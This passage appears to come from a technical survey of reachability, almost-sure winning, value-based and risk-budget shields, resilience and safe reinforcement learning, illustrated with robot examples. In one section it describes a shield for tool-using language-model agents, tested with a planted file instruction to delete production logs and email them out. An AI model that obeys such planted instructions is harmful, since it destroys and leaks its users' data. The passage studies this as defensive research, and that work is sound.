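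*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives an example with three environments. The controller must guess which environment it is in, and only a correct guess leads to the target. Before guessing, it can ask two questions. The first separates environment 1 from the other two, and the second separates 2 from 3. If the first answer identifies environment 1, the controller may guess at once. Otherwise it must ask the second question before guessing.

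Once the controller rules out an environment, it never has to consider it again, so its uncertainty about the environment never grows. In a general POMDP, by contrast, a robot that knows its position may lose track of it after a slippery move. With *k* environments, the set of remaining candidates can shrink at most *k* − 1 times. The paper's algorithm uses this to work recursively, first finding the winning states for smaller sets of candidates and then treating those states as targets when it solves the larger set. The algorithm needs only polynomial memory, and the problem is PSPACE-complete.

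The strategy itself may still need a lot of memory. In a second example, there are *n* pairs of environments. The controller first observes *n* random events, each of which rules out one member of a different pair, and then has exactly *n* guesses for the *n* environments that remain. It cannot waste a guess, so it must remember which member of each pair is left, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities.

Two card games in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* show which kinds of evidence are good enough. In both, the player may look at a random card from the deck, put it back and repeat this as often as desired before making one guess:

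- One card is missing from a deck of 52. The player waits until 51 different cards have appeared and then names the other one. This wins almost surely, because each card that appears is definitely not the missing one.
- One card has a duplicate, so the deck has 53 cards. The player can name the card that has appeared most often, and is more likely to be right after more draws. But any finite series of draws could be misleading, so the player wins only limit-surely.

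The table compares the difficulty of these questions in the three models.

| Question | MDP | Multi-environment MDP | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the controller win almost surely? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it get arbitrarily close to certainty? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |

For any fixed number of environments, both questions about multi-environment MDPs take polynomial time.

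Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, prove that neither answer depends on whether an adversary picks the environment or it is drawn at random, as long as every environment has a positive probability of being drawn. They also give an exponential-space algorithm for approximating the best achievable probability of success, where an earlier method needed double exponential space.

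A designer may be unsure which model is correct and also unable to observe the full state. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies this combination for a different objective, the highest reward that a controller can guarantee within a fixed number of steps. The problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP. It remains PSPACE-complete even if the candidate models have the same transitions and differ only in what the sensors report.

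## When the goal cannot be reached with certainty

Suppose renovations close both the stairs and the door, so the robot can leave the hall only through one of two corridors. A supervisor in each corridor may switch it off. The robot gets through the north corridor with probability 0.99 and the south corridor with probability 0.90.

The almost-sure region now contains only the goal, because either corridor may lead to "off". No move from the hall is forbidden, even though the robot is ten times as likely to fail in the south corridor. Asadi and colleagues note in their later paper on robust MDPs that almost-sure analysis cannot distinguish between strategies when none of them guarantees the goal.

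### Preserving the value

The value of a state, the highest probability of success that any strategy achieves from it, does distinguish between them. The goal has value 1 and "off" has value 0. The corridors have values 0.99 and 0.90, and the hall has value 0.99. In general, the value of a non-target state *s* is the highest expected value of the next state that any action *a* offers:

*v*(*s*) = maxₐ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *v*(*s*′)

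This equation can have more than one solution. If the robot can also wait in the hall, every number from 0.99 to 1 satisfies the equation for the hall. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the least solution gives the true values. We can approximate this solution by starting with 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere and applying the equation repeatedly. After *k* rounds, each number is the highest probability of reaching the target within *k* moves.

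An action preserves the value if the expected value of the next state equals the value of the current one. An optimal strategy takes only such actions. No action can raise the expected value, so a controller cannot make up for a loss. If a strategy has probability *q* of taking an action that lowers the expected value by *d*, it succeeds with probability at most *v* − *qd*. For example, a robot that takes the south corridor one time in ten succeeds with probability 0.981 instead of 0.99.

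In a state with value 1, this rule forbids any move that could leave the almost-sure region, because the values of the possible outcomes average 1 only if each of them is 1. In a state with a lower value, the rule restricts the average but not the individual outcomes. A robot can therefore follow the rule by taking the north corridor and still be switched off.

### Thrifty and equalizing strategies

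Preserving the value is not enough to reach the target. A robot that waits in the hall forever keeps its value of 0.99 but never arrives. By contrast, Bertrand and colleagues show that for an opponent who only wants to keep the play out of the target, any positional strategy that always preserves the value is optimal. The difference between safety and reachability goals therefore remains when neither player can be certain of winning.

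Gambling theory has names for the two things a controller needs. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, apply them to systems that must reach a target before entering a forbidden set, such as an aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision:

- A thrifty strategy never gives away any value. With probability one, every action it takes preserves the value.
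- An equalizing strategy turns the value it has kept into actual success. The expected value that remains in undecided plays shrinks to zero over time.

They prove that a strategy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing.

| What the robot does in the hall | Thrifty | Equalizing | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the north corridor | Yes | Yes | 0.99 |
| Waits 100 moves, then goes north | Yes | Yes | 0.99 |
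| Takes the south corridor | No | Yes | 0.90 |
| Waits forever | Yes | No | 0 |

The equalizing condition is a probabilistic version of the progress requirement. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) traces the thrifty and equalizing conditions to work by Dubins and Savage in 1965. In the games it studies, every strategy is equalizing, so a thrifty strategy is optimal. Bertrand and colleagues prove a similar result for games in which every play ends in either the target or a dead end with probability one.

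In other models, an algorithm has to check for progress separately. For robust MDPs, Asadi and colleagues use an algorithm that improves a strategy by switching to actions with a higher expected value and by running an almost-sure analysis.

### Maximising, meeting a threshold and discounting

Now suppose a third corridor opens. It gets the robot to the goal with probability 0.995, but takes twelve moves, while the north and south corridors take two. Which corridors the robot may use depends on what we ask of it:

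| Requirement | North (0.99) | South (0.90) | Long (0.995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, before the long corridor opens | Allowed | Forbidden | Not available |
| Highest probability, after it opens | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Probability of at least 0.95 | Allowed | Limited | Allowed |
| Highest discounted success, at 0.999 per move | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If the robot must maximise its probability of success, adding a slightly better option rules out the previous best one. The constraint also depends on the exact probabilities. If the long corridor's true probability were 0.985, the robot would have to go north again. The almost-sure region, by contrast, depended only on which outcomes were possible.

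A threshold is less sensitive, because opening the long corridor does not rule out the north one. If the robot must commit to one corridor, the threshold of 0.95 rules out the south one. But if it can choose at random between north and south, it may go south with probability up to 4/9, since 4/9 × 0.90 + 5/9 × 0.99 = 0.95.

Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017), in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, recall that for any threshold below the value, an optimal strategy exceeds the threshold within some fixed number of moves. If a door opens on half of all attempts, the robot needs five attempts to exceed 0.95, although no fixed number guarantees success. Berthon and colleagues also show that finite memory is enough for a controller that must satisfy one requirement on every play and reach a target with at least a given probability.

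With a discount factor λ, success after *n* moves counts as λⁿ, so later success counts for less. At λ = 0.999, the north corridor scores about 0.988 and the long one about 0.983, so the robot must go north. It must take the long corridor only if λ is above about 0.9995.

Chatterjee and colleagues interpret discounting as a random deadline that arrives at each step with probability 1 − λ. The discounted score is the probability of reaching the target before either failure or the deadline. At λ = 0.999, the deadline is about a thousand moves away on average. Even so, the robot accepts twice the risk of being switched off to save ten moves.

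Discounting solves the problem of waiting, because every wasted move lowers the score. Bertrand and colleagues use this to construct optimal strategies for the undiscounted goal. They pick a positional strategy that stays optimal as the discount factor λ approaches one. Such a strategy exists because a finite model has only finitely many deterministic positional strategies. But how close to one λ must be depends on the model.

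A fixed penalty for each move can distort the goal more severely. Suppose success adds one point, each move subtracts one, and the play ends if the robot falls into a pit. If the pit is one move away and the goal is three, the robot scores −1 by falling in and −2 by reaching the goal. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that with these rewards, the controller just tries to end the play quickly. If success added ten points, the robot would go to the goal.

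Another approach compares strategies over long but finite periods. In *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019), one strategy overtakes another if, for every sufficiently late deadline, it is more likely to reach the target in time. The long corridor overtakes the north one at the twelfth move, although it would be useless with a deadline of eleven moves. The paper shows that neither solving a related discounted problem nor minimising the expected arrival time always finds a strategy that no other overtakes.

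### Why a threshold acts as a risk budget

With a threshold, whether a move is acceptable can depend on the risks the controller has already taken. Suppose the robot must cross two floors and reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. On each floor, it can take a careful corridor, which succeeds with probability 0.99, or a quick one, which succeeds with probability 0.96.

| First floor | Second floor | Probability of success | Meets the threshold |
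|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.9801 | Yes |
| Careful | Quick | 0.9504 | Yes |
| Quick | Careful | 0.9504 | Yes |
| Quick | Quick | 0.9216 | No |

The robot may take the quick corridor on one floor but not on both. Whether it may take the quick corridor on the second floor therefore depends on which corridor it took on the first. It arrives on the second floor in the same state either way, so no fixed set of forbidden moves describes this constraint.

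We can restore a fixed set by adding the remaining risk to the state. At the start, the robot is allowed a failure probability of at most 0.05. If it crosses the first floor by the careful corridor, its limit for the second floor is *r*, where 0.01 + 0.99*r* = 0.05, so *r* is about 0.0404. It can then take the quick corridor, which fails with probability 0.04. If it takes the quick corridor first, *r* is only about 0.0104, so it must take the careful corridor on the second floor. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends states in this way, so that a strategy that depends only on the extended state respects the threshold.

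*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) instead tracks how much extra risk the controller's choices have added compared with the safest strategy. The budget for this extra risk is the permitted risk minus the lowest achievable risk, which in the two-floor building is 0.05 − 0.0199 = 0.0301. Taking the quick corridor on one floor uses 0.0297 of the budget, leaving only 0.0004 for the other floor. An "optimistic" version of the method leaves the controller unrestricted until the extra risk exceeds the budget, while a "pessimistic" version restricts it until its choices have proved safe enough.

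Other methods divide the risk budget in advance or during play. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step an allowance and proves that if the allowances sum to at most the permitted risk, the whole run stays within it. For example, allowances of 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on never sum to more than 0.05. The proof assumes that a backup strategy meets the limit from the start. *ProSh* (2025) divides the remaining budget among the available actions and falls back on the action it estimates to be safest if the budget would otherwise run out.

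These budgets limit only the risk of entering a bad state, so a reachability goal still needs a progress requirement.

### Permissive strategies that meet a threshold

For almost-sure winning, the templates of Phalakarn and colleagues could give a fixed list of forbidden moves because no risk of failure was permitted. When the goal only has to be reached with at least a given probability, a designer who wants a similar list has to decide where the controller may take risks.

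*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt et al., 2015) studies this problem for systems with both chance and an opponent. A multi-strategy gives a set of allowed actions for each state. It is sound if the controller meets the threshold from the initial state whichever allowed actions it picks and whatever the opponent does. Each action has a penalty for forbidding it, and the aim is to find a sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty.

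In the two-floor building, a multi-strategy can allow both corridors on one floor if it requires the careful corridor on the other. It cannot let the robot choose which floor, because the allowed actions depend only on the current state. If the quick corridor saves more time on the first floor, the designer can set a higher penalty for forbidding it there, and the method will forbid it on the second floor.

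A multi-strategy can also choose its set of allowed actions at random. In the original hall, with its north and south corridors, a deterministic multi-strategy has to forbid the south corridor to guarantee a success probability of 0.95. A randomised one can allow both corridors with probability 4/9 and only the north one with probability 5/9. The robot then succeeds with probability 0.95 even if it goes south whenever that is allowed. If forbidding the south corridor carries a penalty of 1, randomising reduces the expected penalty from 1 to 5/9.

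When multi-strategies can be randomised, there may be no best one. Dräger and colleagues give an example in which the controller can either stay put or move on to collect a reward. If at each step there is a positive probability, however small, that the multi-strategy forbids staying, the controller eventually has to move on. If the multi-strategy never forbids staying, the controller may stay forever. The penalty can therefore come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. The cause is the same as with the sticky door, where no strategy could allow every winning delay.

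Finding a good multi-strategy is also harder than computing values. Computing the values of an MDP takes polynomial time, but deciding whether some sound multi-strategy stays below a given penalty is NP-hard. Dräger and colleagues use an optimisation solver that finds better multi-strategies as it runs, so a designer can stop it early and still have a sound one.

### Disturbances missing from the model

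Values and risk budgets depend on known probabilities, but sometimes a designer knows that a motor may jam or a wheel may slip and not how often. If we let an adversary cause these events at will, the controller may be unable to win. If we leave them out of the model, we can't use the winning region to distinguish a robot at the edge of a drop from one far from it.

Dallal, Neider and Tabuada proposed a model between these extremes and solved it for safety goals. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, extended the solution to a much wider range of goals. They add disturbance edges to the game graph. When the controller moves, the play may follow one of these edges instead of the chosen arrow. The model makes no assumption about how often this happens, and ranks each state by how many disturbances it takes to defeat the controller:

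- A state has resilience 0 if the controller can't guarantee a win even without disturbances.
- It has resilience *k* if the controller can survive *k* − 1 disturbances but not *k*.
- It has resilience ω if the controller can survive any finite number but not infinitely many.
- It has resilience ω + 1 if the controller can survive infinitely many.

In their example, Alice's father repeatedly asks her to fetch water in a clay jug. If she sends her younger brother, he might drop the jug, so a single disturbance is enough for her to lose. If she sends her older brother, her father may get angry, which she can tolerate any finite number of times. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong.

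To compute the finite ranks, the algorithm first gives resilience 0 to every losing state. It then alternates between two updates until nothing changes:

1. If a disturbance can move the play from an unranked state to one with resilience *k*, the unranked state receives at most *k* + 1.
2. If the environment can ensure that the play either fails or visits a state with resilience at most *k*, the current state receives at most *k*.

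The algorithm finds the states that survive infinitely many disturbances by solving a game in which the environment can trigger disturbances at any time. In total, it solves a number of ordinary games proportional to the number of states.

Suppose the robot drives along a loading dock with three lanes. Lane 1 is next to the edge, and all three lanes lead to the goal. Instead of making its intended move, the robot may slip one lane towards the edge, and a slip from lane 1 sends it over. The ordinary winning region contains all three lanes, so the implied constraint forbids only driving off the edge. But lanes 1, 2 and 3 have resilience 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the most resilient strategy keeps the robot in lane 3 and steers it back there after a slip.

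This preference can disappear if the goal lies near the edge. If the robot can reach the goal only from lane 1, every lane has resilience 1, because the robot must eventually go where a single slip can defeat it. The ranking then no longer favours lane 3 on the way to the goal, even though driving in lane 1 the whole way would expose the robot to a fatal slip for longer. With a safety goal, by contrast, the robot could stay in lane 3 forever.

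Counting disturbances also ignores how likely they are. A route that fails after two common slips ranks above one that fails after a single, very rare slip. A designer who can estimate the probabilities should therefore use values instead. The ranking also depends on what counts as a disturbance. If a supervisor's interventions count, a more resilient robot is also harder to stop, which matters for the comparison with power-seeking.

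For systems that move continuously, *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (2020) counts rare spikes in a disturbance. It divides the space into a grid, computes the most resilient controller for the grid, and transfers that controller to the original system.

Other work measures the size of the disturbances instead of their number. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) uses sets that the synthesis algorithm already produces, such as the successive rounds of an attractor, to compute how large a perturbation a controller can tolerate. In *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2026) look for the controller that withstands the largest disturbance and study the trade-off between the size of the disturbance tolerated and control effort.

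## Enforcing and learning the constraint in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agent has to balance exploration, trying new actions, against exploitation, using the best actions it knows. Exploration conflicts with the implied constraint, because an agent that learns about a pit by falling in has already failed. A designer who has a model of the environment can enforce the constraint from outside the agent, but without a model, the agent has to learn the constraint from data.

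### How a shield works

A shield is a filter between the agent and its environment. It works in three steps:

1. The designer models which transitions are possible and computes the winning region.
2. Before each move, the shield removes every action that might lead outside the region.
3. The agent chooses among the remaining actions and learns from the result as usual.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements the second step as a mask, a list that marks each action as allowed or not. In the office without stairs, where chance controls the door and the corridor, the mask marks the corridor as not allowed whenever the robot is in the hall.

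If the model is right, the agent never makes a forbidden move, even in its first training episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that this holds for any learning algorithm, because the shield does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* adds that a shield for an absolute requirement never blocks an agent that already satisfies it. No safe shield can guarantee this if the requirement permits some risk.

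A shield can't make the agent reach the goal, because it only blocks forbidden moves and doesn't enforce the progress requirement. A robot that may wait in the hall could wait there forever, so staying in a region with a path to the goal is not enough, contrary to what Sheng and colleagues state. By the theorem on fair strategies, an agent that always gives every allowed action a fixed positive probability reaches the goal with probability one. But many learning algorithms explore less over time and may settle on a strategy that never reaches it.

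### Experiments with and without a shield

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested shields on six grid tasks in which the agent cannot see the full state:

- **Obstacle:** cross a maze of traps from an uncertain starting position.
- **Refuel:** cross a grid without running out of energy.
- **Rocks:** collect a valuable rock and deliver it, without picking up a dangerous one.
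- **Avoid and Evade:** reach a goal without being caught by other robots.
- **Intercept:** catch another robot before it escapes.

The experiments used five deep-learning algorithms (REINFORCE, DQN, double DQN, PPO and SAC). Computing each shield took less than three minutes. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and the table gives the average number of episodes in which REINFORCE violated the safety requirement.

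| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theory because the shields used the correct transition graph. The effect on learning was less predictable. In Obstacle, an unshielded random agent crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47, so the shielded agent had far more successes to learn from. In Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner, which earned −100, while the best strategy earned 991.

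Carr and colleagues also gave some agents their belief support, the set of states the agent might be in, as an extra input. This sped up learning, though less than a shield did. It did not prevent violations, because the belief support does not show where an action could lead.

In Evade, the shield made little difference to REINFORCE. It rarely removed an action, and the collisions it prevented were very unlikely anyway. A random agent reached the goal in only 8% of episodes with the shield and about 1% without it.

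In Refuel, the shield made performance worse when episodes were very short. The unshielded agent risked running out of energy and often reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shielded agent went back to recharge and ran out of time. The difference faded as episodes got longer. The shield enforced the constraint for reaching the goal eventually, but short episodes require reaching it by a deadline, which induces a different constraint.

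### When the model is wrong

A shield for a reachability goal needs the exact list of possible transitions, because an extra transition can make the goal look reachable when it isn't. If the model wrongly shows that a locked door might open, the shield may let a robot try that door forever. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the list may include extra transitions, because they only make the shield more cautious.

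*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) uses the winning region as advice instead. In its example, a cleaning robot earns rewards for finding trash, and a user advises it to keep a person in view because trash often appears near people. A shield that enforced this advice would stop the robot from cleaning other rooms. The paper's method adjusts the rewards to favour actions in the region, while still letting the robot learn the best strategy for the original rewards.

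This method did no better than a shield when the advice was right. With wrong advice, it still found the best strategy, and faster than an agent without advice, while the shielded agent never found it. But the agent may violate the advice at any time, so the method is unsuitable for a constraint that must always hold.

### Shields for language-model agents

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) built a shield for agents that use a language model to call software tools. The designer describes the state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has confirmation for a change, and lists the possible outcomes of each call. From logs of earlier runs, the method computes an upper bound, valid for any agent using the shield, on the probability of causing irreversible harm within a fixed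 number of calls. It forbids enough calls to bring this bound below a chosen limit. The agent may always halt and hand control to a person.

If the logs contain too few examples of a call in some state, the method assumes that any listed outcome could have any probability. One experiment used a simulated file system, where the task was to obtain confirmation and then write to a protected directory. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent then caused harm in every trial. The method's shield forbade 4.2% of the state–action pairs and prevented all harm. Forbidding every pair with fewer than ten examples also prevented all harm, but it ruled out 80.2% of the pairs.

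Baheri and Wei then ran the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models for 150 episodes per configuration, testing each language model at two randomness settings. In 39 of the 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. None of the 1,050 episodes with the shield ended in harm, whereas without it the rate ranged from 0% to 84.7% across configurations.

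Success rates show what the shield could not do. At the less random setting, the results were:

| Model | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The mid-sized model improved because, after the shield blocked a premature call, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model kept proposing a forbidden call until the episode ended in a safe halt.

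These models are small by 2026 standards, but the bound covers every agent that respects the shield, however capable. The weak points are the designer's list of outcomes and choice of facts. If an important fact is missing, the bound may be wrong. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected the omission, but passing such a test does not prove that the description is complete.

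### Learning dead ends from medical records

An agent without a model can try to learn which states to avoid. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian et al., 2021) defines a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does, and a rescue state as one from which some strategy reaches a good outcome with probability one. Many states are neither dead ends nor rescue states. In the terms used here, the rescue states form the almost-sure winning region, while dead ends lie outside even the positive winning region.

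The idea came from earlier work by Fatemi and others on agents that explore. The 2021 study adapted it to fixed records, where experimenting would be unethical. It sets up two learning problems:

- In the first, a bad outcome earns −1 and everything else earns 0. The best achievable score after an action, with the sign reversed, is the lowest possible probability of a bad outcome.
- In the second, a good outcome earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The best achievable score is the highest possible probability of a good outcome.

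The agent may then choose an action with probability at most one minus the lowest probability of a bad outcome after that action. If a treatment leads to a dead end with probability 0.8, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time. This rule is weaker than the implied constraint. In the office without stairs, the robot could take the corridor up to half the time under this rule, although a robot that must reach the goal with probability one can never take it.

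Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the intensive-care records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Each state summarised a patient's history in four-hour steps, and the actions were 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained neural networks on 75% of the patients and tested them on 20%:

- The method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death as harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.
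- It identified 2.7% of non-survivors as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.
- Among non-survivors, 32.6% kept the most serious flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

These flags do not prove that the patients were beyond help. The thresholds were an estimated 25% for the lowest probability of death and 75% for the highest probability of recovery, whereas a true dead end would have values of 100% and 0%. Calling a state a dead end is also a claim about every possible future treatment, but the records cover only the treatments that doctors chose. The study did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments, so it shows that the flags predict death, but not that other treatments would have saved the patients.

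### Why no finite sample is enough

Free experimentation doesn't fully solve this problem. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, when the goal is to eventually reach a target, no algorithm can find a nearly optimal strategy with high probability in every MDP using a number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. This holds even if the number of samples may depend on the number of states and actions, the permitted error and the required confidence.

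The proof uses two MDPs, each with a start, a target and a pit. In both, each action moves the token out of the start with the same small probability *p* and otherwise leaves it there.

| | Action 1 may lead to | Action 2 may lead to |
|---|---|---|
| First MDP | Target | Pit |
| Second MDP | Pit | Target |

An agent that knows which MDP it is in can reach the target with probability one by repeating the right action. The other action is forbidden. But until the token leaves the start, both MDPs produce the same data.

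Any strategy's probabilities of success in the two MDPs add up to one, because whichever action finally moves the token leads to the target in one MDP and the pit in the other. No strategy can therefore be nearly optimal in both. If an algorithm has not seen the token leave, it has at least a ½ chance of choosing a bad strategy in one of them. After *N* samples, the probability that the token has never left is at least (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To keep the probability of failure below δ, the algorithm therefore needs

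*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

For δ = 0.05, this is 230 samples if *p* is 0.01 and about 2.3 million if *p* is one in a million. The agent doesn't know *p*, so it can't know when it has enough samples.

Because the winning region does not depend on how likely each transition is, a learner that has never seen a very rare switch-off may wrongly place the corridor inside it. That mistake does almost no harm on a single trip, but in the two MDPs, an agent that keeps repeating the wrong choice will eventually fall into the pit.

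A deadline of *H* steps removes the difficulty. Even the right action then reaches the target with probability at most *Hp*, so if *p* is too small to detect, choosing the wrong action makes little difference. Yang and colleagues prove that, among requirements written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for such goals, the learnable ones are exactly those for which a fixed number of steps always determines whether the requirement is met. "Never enter the pit" is therefore not learnable in this sense either.

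Checking a given strategy is no easier. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) shows that the number of samples needed to certify that a fixed strategy reaches the target with probability one cannot be bounded in terms of the MDP's size and the required confidence alone. This is because a state with a very rare exit can produce the same samples as a state with no exit.

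### Assumptions that restore guarantees

Access to a simulator is not enough by itself, because the result of Yang and colleagues also covers algorithms that can sample any action in any state. But several other assumptions or weaker demands help:

- **A known transition graph.** The designer can compute the almost-sure region without any samples. Learning the highest probability of success when certainty is impossible still requires information about the probabilities.
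- **A known lower bound on every positive transition probability.** After enough attempts, the agent can conclude that a transition it has never seen probably does not exist.
- **A deadline or a discount.** Distant events then matter less, but the goal changes.
- **A best-effort guarantee.** The algorithm reports how far its strategy might be from optimal, but the reported error can be so large that it is useless.

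*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) traces the first assumption to a 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu, and the second to an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues from the same year. Baheri and Wei's shield combines a list of possible outcomes with a limit on the number of calls.

Under the second assumption, the agent can learn the region from relatively few samples. Suppose an MDP has 100 states and four actions, and every positive transition probability is at least 0.1. There are 40,000 conceivable transitions. If the agent tries every action 145 times in every state, it has at least a 99% chance of seeing all the transitions that exist, and can then compute the region. This takes 58,000 samples if the agent can start from any state. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) handles the case where it cannot, by first finding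 a strategy with some chance of reaching each state. The lower bound has to come from knowledge of the system, because samples cannot rule out a still rarer transition.

Certifying a strategy with numerical estimates can take far more data. Akshay and colleagues use the expected time to reach the target as a certificate, since it falls by one on average at each step. With the same lower bound of 0.1 and a state ten steps from the target, their guarantee requires the total error in the transition probabilities to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. This condition seems too strict in practice. They computed certificates for seven models and then changed the probabilities slightly. All seven remained valid, although the condition failed for three of the models.

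An algorithm also does not need a lower bound if a guarantee in the limit is enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives such a guarantee for reachability goals. The agent's strategy approaches the optimum as data accumulate, but no finite amount of data is enough to confirm that it is close.

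## Not knowing which goal will be demanded

So far the controller has known its target from the start, but many machines go into service before anyone knows what their task will be. A hospital courier robot, for example, may have to go to any of several wards and learns which one only when a call comes. Until then, a move that helps it reach one ward may make another unreachable.

Suppose there are *k* possible targets, *T₁* to *Tₖ*. The demand that the controller be ready for all of them can mean four different things:

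- Open now: whichever goal someone demanded at this moment, the controller could guarantee it.
- Open until demanded: one demand will come at an unknown time, and the controller can guarantee the goal whenever the demand comes and whichever goal it names.
- All visited once: the controller can guarantee that a single play visits every target, in any order.
- All visited repeatedly: demands never stop coming, and the controller can guarantee to answer every one.

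A graph with four states, all belonging to the controller, is enough to tell these apart. The two goals, L and R, are absorbing, like rooms whose doors lock behind the robot. State *p* is a landing where the robot can wait or enter either room. State *q* is a landing that it must leave at once, for L or for R. The table lists the states that qualify in this graph and in two variants where the robot can get back out of a room.

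| Ways back out | Open now | Open until demanded | All visited once | All visited repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *p*, *q* | *p* | None | None |
| L to *p* | *p*, *q*, L | *p*, *q*, L | *p*, *q*, L | None |
| L to *p* and R to *p* | All four | All four | All four | All four |

If the robot cannot return from either room, it can reach either one from *p* or *q*, but not visit both, and *p* is the only place where it can wait and keep both reachable. If it can return only from L, it can visit L and then R, but then it is stuck in R. If it can return from both rooms, both goals stay reachable after every move, and the four requirements coincide.

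At *p* in the original graph, the goals stay open even though the robot cannot visit them all. Being able to visit all the goals does not guarantee that they stay open, either. Suppose a conveyor carries the robot from a start state to L and then to R, where it stays. The robot visits both goals, but it cannot meet a demand for L that comes after it has reached R.

### Keeping every goal open

Let *Wᵢ* be the winning region for target *Tᵢ*. Each goal is winnable from the current state exactly when that state is in *W₁* ∩ … ∩ *Wₖ*.

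For goals that must stay open until someone demands one, we also need the set CPre(*Z*), the states from which the controller can make sure that the next state lies in *Z*. It contains the controller states with at least one successor in *Z* and the environment states with all their successors in *Z*. The states that qualify are then

ν*Z*. *W₁* ∩ … ∩ *Wₖ* ∩ CPre(*Z*)

As before, ν stands for the greatest fixed point, which we find by starting with the set of all states and shrinking it. The result is the largest invariant set inside the intersection. From any state in this set, the controller can meet any demand, and it can stay in the set as long as no demand comes. From any other state, either some goal is already out of reach or the environment can make one unreachable within a limited number of moves, and the demand for that goal might come just then.

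In the original graph, *W*_L is {*p*, *q*, L} and *W*_R is {*p*, *q*, R}, so their intersection is {*p*, *q*}. The next round removes *q* because both its arrows leave the intersection, and keeps *p* because *p* has an arrow to itself.

The implied constraint for a robot at *p* therefore changes when the call comes. Before the call, both rooms are forbidden and the robot must wait. The controller is playing a safety game, so it has a most permissive strategy and no progress requirement. The call turns this into a reachability game. If the call is for L, only R is forbidden, and the robot may no longer wait forever.

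If a state is still in the set *j* rounds after the intersection, the controller can keep every goal open for at least *j* more moves from that state. State *q* is removed in the first round. If three more landings in a row led to *q*, and the robot had to leave each one at once, the landing furthest from *q* would stay in the set for three rounds, which would be enough if the call were certain to come within three moves.

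The same formula works for Markov decision processes, where chance replaces the opponent, if *Wᵢ* is the almost-sure region for *Tᵢ* and CPre(*Z*) consists of the states with an action whose possible outcomes all lie in *Z*.

Computing each attractor *Wᵢ* takes linear time, and so does solving a safety game, as Anand and colleagues note. Keeping *k* goals open in a game graph therefore takes *k* + 1 linear-time computations. For 100 goals and a million arrows, that is roughly 100 million elementary steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

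### Visiting every goal in one play

In a generalised reachability game, the controller must visit every target at least once. It can win only from states in the intersection of the *Wᵢ*, but starting there does not guarantee a win, because visiting one target may leave the controller unable to reach another.

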